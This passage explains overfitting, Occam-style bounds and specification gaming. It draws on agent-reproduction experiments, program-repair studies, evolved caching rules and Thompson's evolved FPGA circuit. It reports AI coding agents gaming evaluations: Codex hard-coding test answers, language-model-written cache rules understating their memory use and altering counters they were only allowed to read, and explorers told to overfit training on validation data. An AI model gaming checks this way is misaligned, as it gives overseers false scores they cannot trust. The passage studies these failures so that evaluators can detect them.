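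The description can be short because the referee already knows the methods that were well known before the ImageNet test set existed. Momentum, a standard way of smoothing the steps in gradient descent, is one of them, so the description only has to name it. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, came later and may have become popular partly because it raised ImageNet scores. The description therefore has to explain it, which takes about 100 bits. The description doesn't include the weights, because the referee starts from new random weights and trains the network again.

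The bound is the Occam bound in a version that allows for errors. With probability at least 1 − d, the true error is no higher than the value of p that solves

p = test error + √(2 ln 2 × p(1 − p) × [k + log2(C/d)] / N)

where k is the description length, C is the longest description allowed and N is the number of test images. Arora and Zhang set C at 5,000 bits and d at 5%, and ImageNet has 50,000 images of the kind that researchers had been reusing. One of their examples is ResNet-152, a network with about 60 million weights. Its test error was 4.49%, meaning that the right label was missing from its five best guesses for 4.49% of the images.

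| How English text counts | Referee knows AlexNet's methods | Description of ResNet-152 | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per character | Yes | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| 10 bits per word | Yes | 556 bits | 7.89% |
| 1 bit per character | No | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| 10 bits per word | No | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |

ResNet-152 inherited several procedures from AlexNet, so its description is shorter if the referee may already know AlexNet. Arora and Zhang argue that the referee may, because AlexNet's designers developed it on 2010 data and had to submit their paper before the 2012 contest began. The description is more than twice as long under the strictest count as under the most generous one, but the bound rises by only about two points. Choices about the language matter much less here than they did for the leap-year programs because there are 50,000 tests.

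Still, the referee who knows nothing after 2012 is hypothetical, so the result depends on Arora and Zhang's judgment of what such a person would understand. They take ten bits per word from an 875-word simplified English used in aircraft manuals, and assume that a similar vocabulary would be enough for deep learning. The guarantee also covers only images of the same kind as the original ones. On Recht and colleagues' slightly harder images, ResNet-152's first guess was right 67.0% of the time, down from 78.3% on the originals.

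### Replacing the expert with a fresh agent

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found a way to run something like this test in practice. A language model retains what it learned in training, but a fresh copy of an agent has no information about an earlier agent's experiments except what is in its prompt.

In their experiment, the language model Claude Opus plays three roles. An explorer edits a training script, trains a model, checks its validation score and tries again, sometimes several hundred times. Whenever it sets a new record, the researchers save a checkpoint. A compressor then reads the explorer's logs and code and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or word fragments). A reproducer receives this description, the training data and some starter code. It cannot see the validation data or the explorer's code, and its instructions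 forbid tuning. The researchers also kept a holdout set that no agent saw.

Some of the descriptions are almost readable. One for CIFAR-10 gives the network type, layer size, learning rate and batch size. Another, for a language model, begins "12L 768 6h128 rope rmsn nobias", which an expert could mostly decode.

The researchers counted a checkpoint as reproduced if the explorer's validation result was no more than 5% better than the reproducer's, in relative terms.

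| Task | Validation examples | Checkpoints | Reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene-expression data | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | 5,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Modeling Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Removing noise from images (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
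| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 25,000 | 7 | 5 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 8 | 7 |

The reproducers matched 38 of 41 checkpoints, and doubling the limit to 64 tokens did not change that total. The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close to each other on every task, so there was little overfitting.

The 5% margin makes some of these successes less impressive. When Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers a blank prompt, the reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, with 91.1% accuracy on film reviews and 79.2% on census data. The best models in a companion experiment on the same tasks reached 94.3% and 81.9%, both less than 5% better, so a blank prompt would probably have passed at all eight of those checkpoints. The gene-expression task is much better evidence, because a blank prompt gave only 61.8%, compared with 74.9% for the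 best model in the companion experiment.

The prompt's contribution is clearest in the Wikipedia task, where the explorer's strategy differed from the defaults in about 30 choices. The researchers cut the strategy's description in stages from 64 tokens to four and gave each version to five reproducers. Performance held up until the description was cut from 16 tokens to eight, then dropped sharply. The eight-token version no longer included the batch size and two details of the architecture.

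### Telling the explorer only "better" or "not better"

The companion experiment limited what the explorer could learn. Bertran and colleagues simplified the ladder mechanism so that it returned only one bit, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, these explorers did at least as well on the holdout set as those that received full scores, so the exact scores were evidently of little use.

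This version has a much stronger guarantee. The researchers allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the seventh improvement depends on which six of the other 49 attempts also count. There are about 14 million possibilities, so specifying one takes less than 24 bits. Each possibility leads to one model, so the explorer could have produced at most about 14 million models as its seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, that model's true accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its validation accuracy, with 95% confidence. A sharper calculation for classification tasks reduced the margin to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, depending on the task and the checkpoint.

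A 32-token prompt can contain far more information, up to about 530 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (16.6 bits per token). With 5,000 validation examples, the formula gives a margin of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens and the compressor would write only a tiny fraction of them. For now, the evidence for short prompts comes mainly from the experiments.

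### Telling the agents to overfit

If short prompts work because they are too short to contain details of the validation set, a strategy that depends on those details should fail to reproduce. To test this, the researchers told explorers that their only goal was to maximize the validation score and gave them the validation examples with their labels. On five tasks the researchers also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, and on two they added wrong labels.

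The explorers soon began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of those 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64. The test therefore caught every case of serious overfitting, with a false alarm rate of about 9%. If only 5% of checkpoints had overfitted instead of 37%, the same error rates would make most alarms false.

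The perfect detection rate is less surprising because all the exploits required the validation data during training, and the reproducer didn't have that data. It also had instructions to ignore any part of the strategy that used that data. In the task with 200 images, the prompt was long enough to hold all the labels. Labels for 200 images in ten classes take about 660 bits, and 128 tokens can carry more than 2,000. But the labels would have been useless without the images. The test reliably detects training on the validation set, but there is less evidence that it would detect subtler overfitting, such as a learning rate that happens to suit those particular examples. A learning rate fits easily into a prompt, and the researchers scored the reproducer on the same validation set as the explorer.

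Agents sometimes memorize answers without being encouraged to. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program that identifies which Quran verses were recited in a recording, given a faulty transcript of it. Each agent made three attempts, and all six programs used the same general method. Codex's programs also contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, mostly answers to particular test recordings. Codex's average error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's. Its programs were also longer, at 387 to 486 lines against 202 to 341, so a preference for shorter programs would have favored the ones without memorized answers.

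The researchers then repeated the experiment with a held-out test set, which they told the agents about. They also stopped showing the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorizing stopped, and Codex's programs got better at finding and separating the verses in the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085, down from 0.121. Nobody tried to reproduce the earlier programs from short prompts. But a 32-token prompt would have had room for the general method and hardly any for dozens of answers, so a program reproduced from it would probably have kept the method and lost the inflated score. A failed reproduction is therefore a good reason to distrust a score, but the strategy behind it may still be worth keeping.

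### Which model has the guarantee

The bound for short prompts applies only to the reproducer's model, because that model depends on the validation data only through the prompt. The explorer's model may contain more information from that data. If the two models perform equally well, it is reasonable to think that the explorer's strategy was simple too, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Someone who wants the guarantee can use the reproducer's model. With one-bit feedback this isn't necessary, because the bound for that case covers the explorer's models.

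Both guarantees also assume that the language model was trained without any information about the validation data. But seven of the eight tasks use public data, and Claude's training data almost certainly describes methods that do well on some of them. Arora and Zhang's referee would need 100 bits of explanation to use batch normalization on ImageNet, while the word "BatchNorm", which appears in the CIFAR-10 prompt, is enough for Claude. If years of published scores on a benchmark helped to make a method popular, a short prompt that names the method can use information from those scores that isn't included in the prompt's length.

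Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think that contamination had little effect. The explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and reproducers did worse when the prompt became very short. This is good evidence that Claude had not memorized the winning strategies, but weaker evidence that its general preferences were not shaped by the benchmarks. The researchers agree that the question remains open and suggest repeating the test on data collected after the language model's training ended. The synthetic gene-expression task partly answers the concern, since its data came from a random generator, not a famous benchmark.

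### A trick that fits into five words

None of these experiments included a fault in the scoring itself, so the following is an argument, not a finding. Suppose the script that scores an image classifier has a bug that counts "NaN", the code for an invalid number, as a correct answer. An explorer discovers this by accident when one of its models breaks down and gets a perfect score. The compressor then writes "return NaN for every image". If the reproducer follows that instruction, it also gets a perfect score without having seen a validation image.

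The holdout set wouldn't help, because the same script scores it. The validation and holdout scores would both be 100%, so the checkpoint would count as honest under the researchers' definition, and the successful reproduction would appear to confirm it. One-bit feedback wouldn't help either, since the script would correctly report that the broken model had beaten the previous record. The bounds would also be correct, just as they were for `True` and the careless leap-year checker.

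The NaN trick doesn't depend on the details of particular images, so it still works after compression. It would pass a compression test more easily than some legitimate strategies, such as the two for ImageNet that failed when compressed to 64 tokens. A person reading the prompt would notice this trick at once, but might miss one that looked like an ordinary setting, such as an image size that triggers a different bug.

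## When is the shortest passing program a cheat?

The NaN trick is invented, but real searches have found tricks much like it. The best-documented ones come from automated program repair, where a system takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. The system tries many small edits, called patches, and keeps any that make every test pass. GenProg, an early and influential repair system, uses genetic programming to search for patches. It can delete a statement, insert a copy of another statement from the same program, or replace one statement with a copy of another.

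### Repair by deletion

GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Two related systems, RSRepair and AE, seemed to do about as well. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the published patches on the tests. Of GenProg's 414 patches, only 110 passed every test, and five were correct. The last row of the table is for Kali, a system Qi and colleagues built that only removes functionality.

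| System | Defects tried | Reported fixed | Defects with a patch that passes every test | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The other 304 GenProg patches had passed because the test scripts checked too little. For libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had finished without reporting an error, and never checked the image. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. If a patch broke PHP badly enough to crash the script, GenProg could record a pass.

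Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or making the program stop or return early. In a typical case, only one test used a buggy feature, so deleting the feature made that test pass without breaking any others. Some of these patches left programs unable to do standard jobs such as decompressing files. In libtiff, a faulty safety check rejected input it should have accepted. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let attackers run their own code.

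Kali can delete a statement, force an `if` to always take the same branch, or make a function return early. (The last two add a few characters, but they leave code that never runs and could also be deleted.) With only these edits, it matched or beat the more elaborate systems. For each defect it patched, Kali had at most about 1,700 edits to choose from, so specifying one takes less than 11 bits. If the tests had been 1,000 random draws from the program's ordinary use, the Occam bound would have limited the patched program's error rate to about 1.2%. But the tests were not random draws, and some features had only one test.

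When a patch passes the tests by deleting a feature, repair researchers usually call it overfitting, although the deletion doesn't record anything about the tests. It passes because the tests systematically fail to check that the deleted feature works.

Earlier researchers had asked why GenProg's patches were so much simpler than the ones people wrote for the same bugs. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches were wrong, and that people wrote complex ones because the bugs required them. One earlier study had found that developers could maintain code patched by GenProg with less effort than code patched by people, which is less surprising if most of GenProg's patches just removed something.

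### How often is a passing deletion right?

Deletions pass less often than these results might suggest. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) ran a Java version of Kali on 1,918 failed builds of real software, each with a single failing or crashing test. Kali found a passing deletion for only 52, or 2.7%. Earlier studies had reported 9 to 36%, and Ginelli and colleagues suspect that small or selective benchmarks inflated those figures.

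Of the 52 builds where a deletion passed the tests, only two had a correct one, meaning one that behaved exactly like the developers' own fix. For 24 of the others, the tests didn't check enough of the program's behavior. In 11, a test failed only some of the time and happened to pass when the patch was tried. In nine, the test itself was wrong.

In the remaining six cases, the deletion stopped the failing check from running. For example, one test checked a data record's "priority" entry only if the record had one. The patch deleted the line that added the entry, so the test checked nothing and passed.

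A deletion that passes the tests is poor evidence that the code was unnecessary. Deleting code can still be the right repair, and the developers themselves fixed six of the 52 builds by removing code or undoing a recent change.

### Smaller patches are not better patches

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested directly whether smaller patches generalize better in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* They used 778 faulty programs submitted by students in an introductory programming course. Each exercise had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. They had GenProg search for patches using the instructor's tests and held back the generated ones.

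GenProg found a passing patch for 60% of the programs. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. In a related experiment that used the generated tests to guide the search, GenProg patched a program meant to find the median of three numbers. The patched program passed all six of those tests but returned 8 instead of 6 as the median of 6, 2 and 8.

GenProg normally finishes by undoing every edit that the tests don't require. The usual argument for this step is that a small change has less room to special-case the tests. Smith and colleagues compared patches before and after this step and found no significant difference in their results on held-out tests. RSRepair, which they call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, makes only one edit per patch, and its median patch also passed 75% of the held-out tests.

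The experiment by Smith and colleagues is evidence against trusting small patches, but it leaves open whether a short program is better than a long one. GenProg shrinks the list of changes to a program, which can make the program itself longer, for example by undoing an unnecessary deletion. The result therefore doesn't contradict Helmuth and colleagues, who shrank whole evolved programs and found that this made them generalize better.

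Language models now do much of program repair, and their patches can also pass tests without being right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. One study took 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and found that 68 failed when it ran all the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection. Another study used generated tests to choose patches by two older models. Of the patches that passed, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed tests that the models hadn't seen. After the models revised their patches using feedback from the generated tests, those shares rose to about 25% and 36%.

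A third study strengthened the benchmark's tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Such figures may overstate how many patches are wrong, because a stronger test can also reject a good patch. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the official fix, and then revised the tests. These studies show that passing patches are still often wrong, but they don't compare short patches with long ones.

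### Five missing characters

In one recent search, a cheating program differed from a legitimate one by five characters. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CacheCraft, a project that evolved code to try to reduce the memory language models use. While a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, and with long prompts these can take up more memory than the model itself. CacheCraft searched for rules for choosing which tokens' results to keep. Each rule scores every token and is supposed to keep the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the memory budget.

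The selection step originally read

`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

The function `np.argpartition` rearranges the tokens' positions so that those of the k highest scores come last, and `[-k:]` then takes the last k. Suppose four tokens, numbered from 0 to 3, have scores of 3, 9, 1 and 7, and the budget is two. The function returns a list such as 0, 2, 3, 1, and the slice keeps 3 and 1. In two of the four runs in one set of experiments, the search changed the line to

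`return np.argpartition(scores, -k)`

The program now returned all four positions, and the surrounding code kept whatever it returned. With a budget of 12% of the tokens, both runs scored 95.6 on RULER, a benchmark of tasks with long prompts, compared with 95.7 for the model without compression. The scores were suspiciously close, so the researchers inspected which tokens the programs kept and found that they had discarded none.

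When the researchers restored the slice and made the evaluator check the number of tokens kept, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the project's best legitimate rule. The exploit had hidden the 41-point difference between the two programs, because ranking doesn't matter when a program keeps every token. A program that skipped the scoring formula and returned every position would have kept the same tokens and been much shorter.

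The same deletion reappeared in a later run. After 1,073 iterations, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7 at a slightly larger budget, close to the project's best rule. By iteration 1,264, the search had replaced it with a program that scored 95.6 and lacked the slice. The researchers had marked the selection step as off limits, but the search software neither mentioned the markers to the language model nor enforced them.

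### Caching rules that understated their memory

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) ran into a similar problem in *VULCAN* with a more ordinary kind of cache, which keeps some data in fast storage. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write rules for choosing what to remove when the cache is full, and scored the rules in a simulator. A rule can store extra information about each object, such as how often programs have used it, but it must declare how many bytes this takes. The simulator uses that number to check whether another object fits.

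Evolved rules declared 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. This let the cache hold more than its size limit allowed, so it could answer a larger share of requests. According to the paper's main text, several of the fifty rules did this, including the best one; according to the appendix, all fifty did. Some of the best rule's success was real, because it still beat a simple first-in, first-out cache by 1.2 to 13.7% after the researchers corrected it by hand.

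Length is no help with this exploit, because a false `16` has as many characters as a true `40`.

The researchers then tried a more capable coding agent, which could read the simulator's code. None of its ten rules understated their memory, but four changed internal counters that they were only allowed to read. One rule had a serious memory bug in the function for removing a particular object. The evaluator never called that function, so an empty function would have scored the same.

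### What a missing requirement does to the shortest program

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from evolutionary search researchers, includes a simple example. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

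A sorting program's output has to be in order and contain the same items as the input. Here is how a few Python expressions do on each requirement, where `x` is the input list.

| Program | Characters | Output in order? | Same items as the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` | 1 | Only if the input was | Always |
| `[]` | 2 | Always | Only if the input is empty |
| `x[:1]` | 5 | Always | Only if the input has at most one item |
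| `sorted(x)` | 9 | Always | Always |

If the evaluator for a sorting task checks only that the output is in order, `[]` gets full marks. If it checks only that the output contains the same items as the input, `x` gets full marks by returning the input unchanged. Both programs are much shorter than `sorted(x)`, and both would still pass if the evaluator tested more random lists.

Dropping a requirement from an evaluator never makes the shortest passing program longer, because every program that passed before still passes. It often makes the shortest passing program shorter, because meeting a requirement usually takes some code, which a program can leave out once the evaluator stops checking that requirement.

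A strong preference for brevity would make this much worse. The slice in CacheCraft is five characters long, or 40 bits at eight bits a character. Solomonoff's prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit, so it would give the version without the slice about a trillion times the weight of the version with it.

CacheCraft's score had no penalty for length, and the search deleted the slice anyway because discarding tokens lowers accuracy. But many requirements have no effect on the score. For example, a check that protects a program from malicious files makes no difference on tests with ordinary files. A search without a length penalty might keep the check, but with a penalty, deleting it would improve the score. The shrinking procedure that Helmuth and colleagues used would also delete it, since every test result would stay the same.

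A test can also fail to require the skill it is meant to measure. In another anecdote from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, researchers evolved small neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last earned it a reward. A network that could learn to recognize the objects would have needed more connections for no benefit. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

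This argument assumes that the evaluator accepts every correct program. If the answer key is wrong, a correct program may fail, and the shortest passing program may be longer than the correct one because it has to reproduce the key's errors. A systematic error adds little length, though, because it takes few bits to encode.

### Hard-coded answers are long

Memorized answers are different because, as with the table of leap years, each new test makes the program longer. If an evaluator has 100 sorting tests, each with ten two-digit numbers, and checks both requirements, storing the sorted lists takes at least 3,100 characters. `sorted(x)` takes nine, so preferring the shorter program selects the right one. If the evaluator checks only the order, however, `[]` also passes and is shorter than `sorted(x)`.

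Testing on held-out lists would also expose a program that stores the answers, but not one that always returns `[]`. Preferring shorter programs is therefore most useful against a kind of cheating that held-out tests also catch, so it is most valuable when such tests are hard to get.

Some exploits add code without storing any answers. In one of the digital-evolution anecdotes, the evaluator compared each program's output with target files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to every program in the population. The instruction to delete a file adds some length, but that length doesn't grow with the number of tests. If the intended task is at all complicated, a program like this can easily be shorter than one that does the task.

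Language models also write cheats that add code. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classified the mistakes language models made when repairing programs. About 16% of them passed all the developers' tests but were still wrong. According to the paper, such patches may contain unnecessary conditions or rules tailored to particular tests. A reviewer suspicious of extra code might catch some of these. But correct repairs often add conditions too, so the reviewer would have to read the code instead of just measuring its length.

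### Is it the evaluator's fault?

One reply is that in all these cases the search did its job and the evaluator was faulty. Poudel and colleagues take this view of CacheCraft, treating the missing slice as a sign that the evaluator lacked a check, and the remedy was to add one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts an argument on the same point. Physicists had asked for help finding low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms in the same place. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, the search team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?"

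The reply is right about the cause, and adding a check can work. But this doesn't restore the case for trusting short programs, because people look at length to decide whether to believe a score. If they knew that the evaluator covered everything they wanted, the remaining danger would be that a program had passed by luck, and brevity is good evidence against that. If the evaluator has left something out, the shortest passing program is the one most likely to have left it out too. Someone who doesn't know whether the evaluator is complete can't tell whether brevity should make them more or less confident.

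Fixing one gap in an evaluator does not show that it is complete. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search returned arrangements that violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. Qi and colleagues repaired GenProg's test scripts, added tests that exposed its wrong patches, and ran it again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, GenProg produced no patches.

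Fixing the tests didn't lead GenProg to correct patches, though producing no patch is better than producing a wrong one. It failed probably in part because there were very few correct patches it could find. SPR, a later system, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could express only three of those. Prophet, which learned what a good patch looks like from patches people had written, fixed 14 defects correctly. It used information that was not in the tests and that a preference for shorter patches could not have provided.

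Short passing programs can still help to find gaps in an evaluator. If a short program passes without code that a longer one has, the tests don't require that code, and somebody can ask what it was for. In CacheCraft, that question would have led directly to the slice. Ginelli and colleagues recommend using deletions that pass the tests in much this way, as hints that the tests are weak or faulty. For 19 of their 52 builds, the developers eventually fixed the tests rather than the program.

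## What did a very small evolved circuit depend on?

A solution found by automated search can depend on test conditions that nobody thought to specify. The best-known example is a tiny electronic circuit that distinguishes a low tone from a high one. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how Thompson evolved it at the University of Sussex. The circuit worked partly because of physical properties of the chip that appear nowhere in its design.

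Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that people can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. His chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and he used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbors, combines up to three of them in a logic gate, and passes signals on. Eighteen bits determine what a cell does, so 1,800 bits specify the whole circuit.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

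The search used a genetic algorithm, which works on strings of bits much as genetic programming works on programs. It began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage over each burst. The score was

score = |k1 × A − k2 × B| / 10

where A is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone, B is the sum for the 10 kHz tone, and k1 and k2 are constants. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with some splicing and an average of 2.7 random bit changes per string.

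Thompson made the constants unequal so that a plain wire from input to output, which is useless for this task, would score zero. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so with equal constants a wire scored a little above zero, and the search got stuck on wires. A difference of less than 1% between the constants was enough to correct this.

The run lasted two to three weeks. The table describes the output of the best circuit at various stages.

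| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high | Mostly low |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Low, with rare spikes | High, with rare spikes |
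| 4,100 | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |

The high and low outputs swapped during the run, which didn't affect the score because the formula ignores the sign. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after about 900 generations without visible change.

Thompson writes that some of the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors. Digital designers follow rules that give each gate time to settle at high or low before anything else uses its output. Thompson's search had no such rules, so it could also use whatever the gates did before they settled.

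### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which parts of the circuit mattered, Thompson first traced every path that could carry a signal to the output. About half the cells and wires were on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its gate's output at 0 or 1, and repeated the test for longer than usual. If the score didn't fall, the program left the cell fixed and tried another. Fixing any one of a few cells had an effect too small for the program to detect, but fixing them all did noticeable harm. Thompson tested these by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change.

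Thompson was left with 32 cells, some of which had no path to the output. Holding one of these constant, in the top-left corner, caused stray pulses, or a short delay when the tone changed. Holding another constant, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit's performance, even though its gate's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

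Popular accounts exaggerated the effect of the disconnected cells. Davidson (1997), in the New Scientist article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, reported 32 essential cells plus five with no path to the output, and wrote that the circuit stopped working without those five. *On the Origin of Circuits* (Damn Interesting, 2007) gives a total of 37 cells and reports that the circuit could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five. Thompson's own paper gives 32 as the number of cells in use and reports that only one of the disconnected cells caused severe damage when disabled.

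The score didn't reward small circuits. Thompson tentatively suggests that the circuit was small because this kind of genetic algorithm tends to favor designs that most random changes don't harm, and a circuit with fewer working cells has fewer places where a change can do damage.

### Heat, cold and a move across the chip

During the run, the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that 10-degree range. It also handled frequencies that weren't used in the search. Its output was a steady 5 volts at 4.5 kHz and above, and a steady 0 volts at 1.6 kHz and below. Both test tones were well within these ranges.

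Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb. The output for the 10 kHz tone, which had been steady, now dropped to 0 volts a small fraction of the time. To cool the chip, he opened all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts a small fraction of the time. Temperature changes the resistance, capacitance and delays in a chip, and the circuit's timing depended entirely on these properties.

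Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previous best individual lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations in the new region, performance was perfect again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best individual also did worse there, but another worked perfectly.

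The 1996 tests don't support the many retellings in which the circuit worked on one patch of one chip and failed everywhere else. Moving the best circuit to another region of the same chip lowered its score modestly, and the population already contained a design that suited the new region. Davidson reported that another design worked there, but Damn Interesting's account leaves this out. Thompson didn't try other chips in 1996, though he expected trouble. When he later loaded the circuit onto a nominally identical chip, it performed worse but did not fail completely.

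Still, a 7% loss is serious for a part that is supposed to produce a steady output. Someone who had seen only the original chip, at its usual temperature, would have had no warning of the loss. The tests used only two tones and were run on one piece of silicon in one room.

### A timer that nobody could find

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell spent months trying to work out how the circuit measured time. They reported in 1999 that it distinguished the two tones within 200 nanoseconds after the input dropped from high to low. Before the drop, the input had been high for 500 microseconds if the tone was 1 kHz, or for 50 microseconds if it was 10 kHz, so something in the chip had to retain a trace of how long the input had been high.

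But the gates appeared to do nothing in the meantime. According to the logic diagram, the feedback loops in most of the circuit settled within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. Power consumption fell to its resting level. Thompson and Layzell routed internal signals to the chip's pins and saw no activity, and a detector they built for very short pulses picked up none.

They simulated the circuit with many combinations of delays and stray capacitances, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones. A version built from separate small chips also failed. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere in the FPGA slowly charged or discharged while the input was high. They did understand how the rest of the circuit turned this small effect into a clean output. The disconnected cells were on or next to the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and seemed to change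 those signals' delays slightly.

Thompson and Layzell compared the circuit's first ancestor that responded to frequency at all with its immediate predecessor, which did not. The two had identical logic diagrams, so an engineer couldn't have told from the diagrams which one responded. The mutations had changed such things as where a gate took an input that it didn't use. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field, that some of the final circuit's mechanisms were still not fully understood when they wrote.

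### The evolved radio

Layzell also evolved circuits from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The goal was a circuit that produces a regular wave (an oscillator) at 25 kHz without using capacitors. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, report that 10 of 20 runs succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency.

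Some of the other circuits also scored well, but they weren't oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Random arrangements of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so to get the search started, Layzell had given credit for strong output even if it was only noise. The computers' signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

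The evaluator was meant to reward circuits for producing a wave, but it also rewarded these circuits for receiving one from the computers. Their scores would have stayed high for as long as the computers were on.

Layzell's other circuits did oscillate, but some depended on equipment around them. In earlier experiments, certain circuits worked only while the oscilloscope he used to observe them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading the design restarted them whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. In another case, swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

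Other groups have had similar results. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports that the frequencies of oscillators evolved on FPGAs varied with the temperature and the piece of silicon. The oscillators also met their target through aliasing, where a measurement registers a fast wave as a slower one. They produced a multiple of the target frequency, which the evaluator recorded as the target. Layzell had chosen measuring equipment that avoids this problem.

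### The experiment on modern chips

This line of work nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the type of chip Thompson used. Other manufacturers kept their settings formats secret, so researchers could no longer evolve the bits directly. Engineers later worked out the format of another chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used that chip to repeat one of Thompson's earlier tasks, evolving an oscillator without a clock.

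The researchers first loaded a simple hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%, so even a conventional layout runs at somewhat different speeds on different chips if it has no clock. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others. It produced no output on two of them and a different wave at a different frequency on the third.

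The circuit also depended on temperature. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62°C, the output's frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to zero. It recovered when the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7°C, it had to warm up for several minutes before it produced the evolved wave.

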